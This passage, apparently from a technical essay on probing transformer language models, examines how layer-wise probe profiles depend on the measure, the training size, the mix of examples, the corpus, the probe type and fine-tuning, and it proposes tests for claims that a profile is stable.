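The sums start at layer 1. Suppose the scores for a four-layer model are 80, 88, 91, 92 and 92 as layers 0 to 4 become available. The gains from layers 1 to 4 are 8, 3, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is (1×8 + 2×3 + 3×1 + 4×0)/12, or about 1.4.

Both measures put the main tasks in the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles, coreference. The smaller BERT-base showed the same general order. But the two measures gave different depths. For many tasks, the largest gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that probes can guess the labels of many examples from shallow cues in early layers, while harder examples take more layers. Their results are therefore better evidence for the order of the tasks than for the layer where BERT handles each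 one.

Both measures are also averages, which can hide the shape of a profile. If half the gain comes at layer 1 and half at layer 11, the expected layer is 6, even though layer 6 contributed no gain. When the mixing weights are almost equal across layers, as they were for classifying the relation between two phrases, the centre of gravity is near the middle of the network because the middle is the average of all the layer numbers.

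The order doesn't hold for every sentence either. In one about a player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, the probes first labeled Toronto as a city. They changed the label to a sports team only after identifying Toronto as the one being beaten, so a later stage of the pipeline seems to have corrected an earlier one.

### Similar profiles in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. The models had 12 to 48 layers, and the texts came from six languages. One set of probes predicted a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense. The study used 70% of the words in each language for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

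| Probe | Accuracy for the base form | Accuracy for inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8–1.0 in the first layers, then falling | Mostly 0.9–1.0 at every layer |
| MLP with 64 hidden units | Higher overall, falling less | Mostly 0.9–1.0 at every layer |
| Random forest | Not tested | 0.65–0.90, falling with depth |

The general pattern appeared in all the models, but its strength varied. Linear probe accuracy for the base form fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-large but fell much less in Pythia-6.9B. Among the languages, Turkish had the steepest fall, from 0.95 to 0.25.

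This agreement is good evidence that transformers trained in different ways arrange these two properties similarly, but weaker evidence that the profile depends on the model alone. All the models in a language shared the same labelled words, so any quirk of those words would appear in every profile. A shape that 25 models share could also come from the task. The profile for inflection also varied with the probe. It fell with the random forest, which combines many decision trees, and was flat with the other two probes.

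The early peak for the base form also has a simple explanation. A word nearly determines its base form, so a probe can succeed by recognising words. Selectivity for this task was close to zero at every depth, so the probes learned random labels for words about as well as the real ones. The profile shows where a probe can identify a word rather than a separate stage at which the model computes its base form.

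Inflection does not always give a flat profile. In *Case–Number Dissociation in Finnish Noun Embeddings*, Nikolaev, Chuang and Baayen found that accuracy on inflected nouns rose from 67% at layer 1 of a Finnish BERT to 86% at layer 12. They gave the model single words without a sentence, built a vector for each form from estimated parts for its stem, case, number and so on, and checked whether the form's real vector was the closest match to the built one. The model, language, input and measure all differ from those of Li and Subramani, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither gives a general profile of inflection in transformers.

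### Why a perfect probe would find no peak

The strict view has a theoretical argument on its side, known as the data-processing inequality. It is the formal version of the earlier point that computing one layer from another can't add information about a label. If T is the label, S is the sentence, H₁, H₂ and so on are the full sets of token vectors at each layer, and I stands for mutual information, then:

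I(T; S) ≥ I(T; H₁) ≥ I(T; H₂) ≥ …

Deeper layers can therefore only match or fall below earlier ones.

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that if the model never gives two different sentences the same vectors, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from any layer. No information is then lost, so every "≥" becomes "=". They consider it mild to assume that the vectors always differ, because vectors can take continuous values and an exact match between two sentences is extremely unlikely. They don't account for the limited precision with which real computers store numbers.

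With unlimited data and an unrestricted probe, the layer profile would be flat at the highest score achievable from the sentence itself. Under a similar assumption, the profile for a probe that reads a single token's vector would rise at layer 1 and then stay flat, because the vector depends only on the token at layer 0 but also depends on the rest of the sentence from layer 1 onward. In a left-to-right model, the same would be true of the last token.

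If accuracy rises from 70% at layer 3 to 90% at layer 12, the information behind the extra 20 points was already present at layer 3. It was easier to extract at layer 12 with that probe and that number of training sentences.

In theory, BERT's vector for a word contains at least as much information about part of speech as a vector that depends only on the word, because BERT's vector identifies the word. Real measurements can violate this inequality. In Turkish, the best part-of-speech probes that Pimentel and colleagues could train left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits with the word-only vectors. The probes had 37,769 training words, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the limited data. A higher score at one layer likewise doesn't show that another layer lacks the information.

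This argument rules out one reading of a peak, but profiles can still be useful. A model's later layers can perform only limited computations on their input, so they too depend on how easily information can be extracted. But they aren't linear probes, and the information a probe extracts easily may not be what the model uses.

### Usable information and the error floor

For the formal definition of ease of extraction that they called for, Pimentel and colleagues named a 2020 proposal by Xu and colleagues as a possible candidate. That proposal defines usable information, or V-information, which limits the calculation to a chosen family of probes V:

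I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest expected log loss that any probe in the family V can reach without seeing the activations R, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest it can reach with them. The difference between the two is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the information a linear probe can extract if V contains only linear probes.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose two independent values are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is positive. A linear probe on the two values gets 0 bits of usable information, because neither value is correlated with the label. If the next layer multiplies the values, the product is −1 when the label is 1 and +1 otherwise. That layer contains no new information, but a linear probe on it gets the full 1 bit because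 the layer has computed the product, which the probe could not do.

H_V(T | R) is the error floor, measured as log loss. A profile of usable information therefore ranks layers by their floors, and its definition does not include training size. A probe trained on n examples only estimates the usable information, and underestimates it by the probe's excess loss above the floor.

If two layers' learning curves cross, as they did for layers A and B, an experiment with few labels ranks the layers in the wrong order, even though the usable information in each layer stays the same.

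This makes the middle position precise, but the floor still depends on the probe family, so linear and nonlinear probes can rank the layers differently even with unlimited data. With a fixed weight penalty, the floor also depends on the scale of the activations.

The floor also depends on the text, because the expected loss is an average over sentences and changes with the mix of sentences. Under the middle position, the definition of a profile therefore still depends on the corpus, though not on training size.

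### The mix of examples in the test set

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed how much the mix of short and long examples can affect a layer profile. They repeated the pipeline experiment on BERT-base with seven tasks and confirmed the earlier findings, but disputed what those findings meant, because some tasks depend on distant words more often than others do. They defined context length as the distance from the first to the last token an example involves, and calculated the expected layer separately for short and long examples. In four tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, adding longer examples raised the expected layer.

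Differences in context length can reverse the order of two tasks. Within any given range of context lengths, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than named entities, such as people and places. But when the relations all had long contexts (nine tokens or more) and the entities had short ones (three to five), the relations had the higher expected layer.

An invented example shows how that happens. Treat the expected layer as an average over examples.

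| | Short examples | Long examples | Average if 80% are short | Average if 80% are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Named entities | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Relations come one layer earlier than names in both groups. But if the dataset has mostly long relations and mostly short names, the average layer is 5.4 for relations and 4.6 for names, so relations seem to come later.

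Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks by choosing a different mix of lengths for each task's test examples, without changing the model's weights or the trained probes. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so about 96% of them could not be produced this way. Some of the 196 also require extreme mixes that no ordinary corpus would have. A more realistic comparison gave both tasks in a pair the same mix of lengths. This widened one gap by 1.24 layers and narrowed another by 0.73, so the choice of examples can matter as much as many published differences between tasks.

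Even a single task can combine several profiles. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) probed a Dutch BERT and the multilingual BERT for parts of speech. Probes at every layer of both models were right for 85% of the test words, so the shape of the profile came from the remaining 1,720. On these, scores for classes with a fixed set of words, such as determiners, improved up to about layer 6 and then levelled off. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in later layers, and scores for verbs kept improving for longer than scores for nouns. A corpus with many difficult adjectives could therefore produce an earlier peak than one with many difficult verbs.

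### Another corpus

The same Dutch experiments also offer some of the better evidence that layer profiles are stable. De Vries and colleagues used two corpora with the same kind of annotation but different genres of text. The curves of mixing weights over the layers were mostly the same in the two corpora, for parts of speech and for grammatical relations. The curves for multilingual BERT, however, always peaked earlier than those for the Dutch model. If profiles depended mainly on the corpus, the curves should have differed more between corpora than between models.

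*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) found much less stability. The study trained probes on essays by language learners to predict the writer's level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. It used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, and tested five types of probe at every fifth layer of seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The score was quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large errors count more than small ones.

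| Test essays | Average over all probes | Three surface features only | Lead of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same nine corpora as the training essays | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a corpus left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The surface features were essay length, sentence length and word length. On familiar corpora, probes in the middle layers did best, especially in the larger models. On a corpus left out of training, scores fell at every layer, and the best model and the best type of probe changed irregularly from layer to layer. The results on familiar corpora therefore give little reason to choose a middle layer for rating learners' essays from a new corpus.

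A shortage of training data can't explain the fall. Holding out 20% of all essays leaves about 4,840 for training, while leaving out one corpus leaves between 4,697 and 5,840. More likely, the probes learned to recognise the corpora. Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1, and only one of the 488 essays in an English corpus is below it. A probe that recognises Italian can therefore rule out the higher levels without measuring the quality of the writing.

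Part of the fall in kappa probably comes from the test set. When a test set mixes corpora, a probe can get a higher kappa by separating weak corpora from strong ones. On a single corpus, it has to rank essays that are closer in level. Testing the original probes separately on held-out essays from each familiar corpus gives a fairer comparison, though the curves were still less stable on the unfamiliar corpora.

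The Dutch and learner-essay results also concern different kinds of stability. De Vries and colleagues trained new probes for each corpus and compared the resulting curves. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained probes on eight corpora and tested them on the ninth. The same layer could be the best place to train a probe on every corpus even if none of those probes worked on any other corpus. Stable curves matter for claims about where a model makes a feature easy to read, while a detector used on new kinds of text needs probes that work across corpora.

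### Another measure

Changing the measure can change the profile even when the text stays the same. Mixing weights, for example, depend partly on the size of the activations. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that XLNet, a model related to BERT, has much smaller vectors at its input layer than at its other layers. A probe has to give that layer a large weight for it to have much effect on the mix, so a large weight doesn't show that the layer is especially informative.

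Suppose a probe needs equal contributions from layers 2 and 10. If their vectors are equally long, each layer gets a weight of 1/2 and the centre of gravity is 6. If the vectors at layer 10 are ten times as long, layer 10 needs only 1/11 of the weight, and the centre of gravity moves to (2 × 10 + 10 × 1)/11, or about 2.7, even though both layers are as useful as before.

Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained separate probes at each layer and measured description length. Their compression score is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. On five tasks, linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. All three models had 12 layers and a hidden width of 768, and the tasks and probes were the same, so this is good evidence that the model itself affects the profile. The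 profiles may differ because the models had different training objectives.

They still summarised each profile by a centre of gravity, this time using compression scores as the weights. A useless layer has a compression of 1, not 0, so it still adds weight and pulls the centre of gravity towards the middle for tasks with low compression. For example, if layer 12 scored 3 and layers 0 to 11 each scored 1, the centre of gravity would be 6.8, although only layer 12 was useful. Using the full curve, or calculating the centre of gravity from compression minus 1, avoids this problem.

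Accuracy and selectivity can also lead to different conclusions, as they did for part-of-speech probes on ELMo. All these measures assess how well a probe can read a feature, but a model might not use the feature in the layer where it is easiest to read.

#### Removing a feature

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a feature. They trained a linear probe for the feature, removed from the activations the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of BERT-base on the altered activations and measured how well it predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test the words were included in its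 input.

| Feature removed from the last layer | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could predict where phrases started fairly well (always giving the most common answer would score 59%), but removing this information did no harm. Across the six features tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the harm from removal.

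The experiment also gave a different profile over the layers. A probe could identify parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information reduced word-prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 percentage points, whereas the pipeline puts parts of speech first. For named entities, the upper layers mattered most, in line with the pipeline. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, layer 3 and its neighbours became important for parts of speech, along with layer 12. Both versions used the same weights, so the change in input alone had changed the profile.

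Removal also has limits, because it takes out only information that a linear probe can find and may take out related information too. The number of directions removed also varied between features, so the amount of damage is not a fair way to rank their importance. Still, a probe profile and a removal profile measure different things, so they can peak at different layers without either being wrong.

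The 2026 version of Li and Subramani's 25-model study, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, supports the same conclusion. It reports that steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter a property, worked less well in middle layers that compress their activations into very few dimensions, even though probe accuracy in those layers remained high.

#### The steepest rise

Another measure is the layer where a feature emerges. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained linear probes on four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness, and chose the layer where the probe's score rose most from one layer to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness.

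The steepest rise and the peak usually occur at different layers. In the invented 12-layer profile used earlier to compare rules for naming a peak, accuracy rises most at layer 2 but is highest at layer 9. Instead of accuracy, Palit and colleagues use the activation vector multiplied by the probe's direction, averaged over examples that contain the concept. If the vectors become longer with depth, this score can rise even when the two classes are no easier to tell apart. Before alteration, the average toxicity score was 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama, so the scale differs between models. Dividing each layer's score by the spread of scores at that layer would make the increases between layers easier to compare.

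### When the model itself has changed

All the comparisons of corpora, examples and measures above kept each model's weights fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can change the profile for a different reason. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base on training sets of different sizes and probed each resulting model with the same data. The "data size" in their title is therefore the number of fine-tuning examples, not the number used to train the probe.

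The next table gives probe accuracy, in percent, for detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The fine-tuning task was to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The accuracies combine the original model's scores with the changes the paper reports.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
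| None | 53.6 | 75.9 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| 1,000 | 53.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| 2,500 | 54.0 | 75.9 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| 7,000 | 54.3 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| 364,000 | 55.5 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |

With the full fine-tuning set, accuracy fell by 29 points at layer 12 and by 13 at layer 7, while layer 2 hardly changed. Layer 7 replaced layer 12 as the best of the four layers. Repeated runs of some experiments varied by about a point either way, so the small differences between layers 11 and 12 in the middle rows are not reliable. The change in the last row is far too large to be noise.

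A larger fine-tuning set contains more varied examples, but it also means more updates to the weights, because the model goes through the whole set five times. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues went through the full set once and repeated the smaller sets until the number of updates matched, which takes about 52 passes with 7,000 examples. Accuracy at layer 12 was then 73.3% with the full set, 73.2% with 7,000 examples and 75.1% with 2,500. Layer 11 was the best of the four layers in all three cases. Most of the change therefore came from the number of updates, not the variety of examples.

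The fine-tuning task also matters. Training BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical raised accuracy on swapped words by 6.2 points at layer 12, and by 4.9 points with only 1,000 examples. Such training rewards sensitivity to word order, while training to compare the meaning of questions may not.

Fayyaz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a reasoning task usually moved the centre of gravity to earlier layers. If two teams probe versions of a model with different fine-tuning, their profiles may differ because the models do, and more probing data won't make them agree. To find the cause of a disagreement, the teams can run each other's probing code on the same saved weights. If the profiles then match, the disagreement came from the models; otherwise, it came from the data, readout, probe or measure.

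### Tests for a claim that a profile is stable

The easiest test is to divide the labelled sentences into two disjoint halves, keeping related sentences together, and produce a complete profile from each half, with its own training and test sets. The halves should be compared with each other, because comparing either one with the full dataset would also change the number of training sentences. The comparison should check whether the most accurate layers overlap and whether the same layers are clearly less accurate in both halves. A high correlation between the two curves is not enough. For example, accuracies of 60, 70, 80, 85 and 84 over five layers have a correlation of 0.998 with accuracies of 60, 70, 80, 84 and 85, but the first curve peaks at the fourth layer and the second at the fifth.

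If the two halves agree, the profile is repeatable at that training size, but the same layer could score highest in both because its probe learns faster. The experimenter therefore also has to increase n, ideally by several doublings, and check whether the layers stay in the same order. The LSTM peaks that moved between 1% and 100% of the training sentences could have matched across halves at either size.

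A second corpus should use the same definition of the feature but have different topics, sources and proportions of each label. Training new probes on it tests whether the feature is still easiest to read from the same layers, while applying the old probes without retraining tests whether what they learned carries over. Separate results for groups such as short and long examples help to show whether a shift between the corpora comes from their different mix of examples.

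The experimenter can repeat the sweep with another type of probe, such as a small MLP, and tune both types at each layer. If the linear profile falls with depth but the MLP profile stays flat, the later layers still encode the feature in a nonlinear form. The experimenter should then claim only that the feature becomes less linearly readable.

The last change is to measure log loss or description length, which can reveal differences that accuracy hides. Bootstrap intervals help to tell a real disagreement between measures from noise. To claim that the model uses the feature at a certain layer, the experimenter also needs to remove the feature there and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. A profile that holds for one corpus and one type of probe is still useful, as long as the paper names both.
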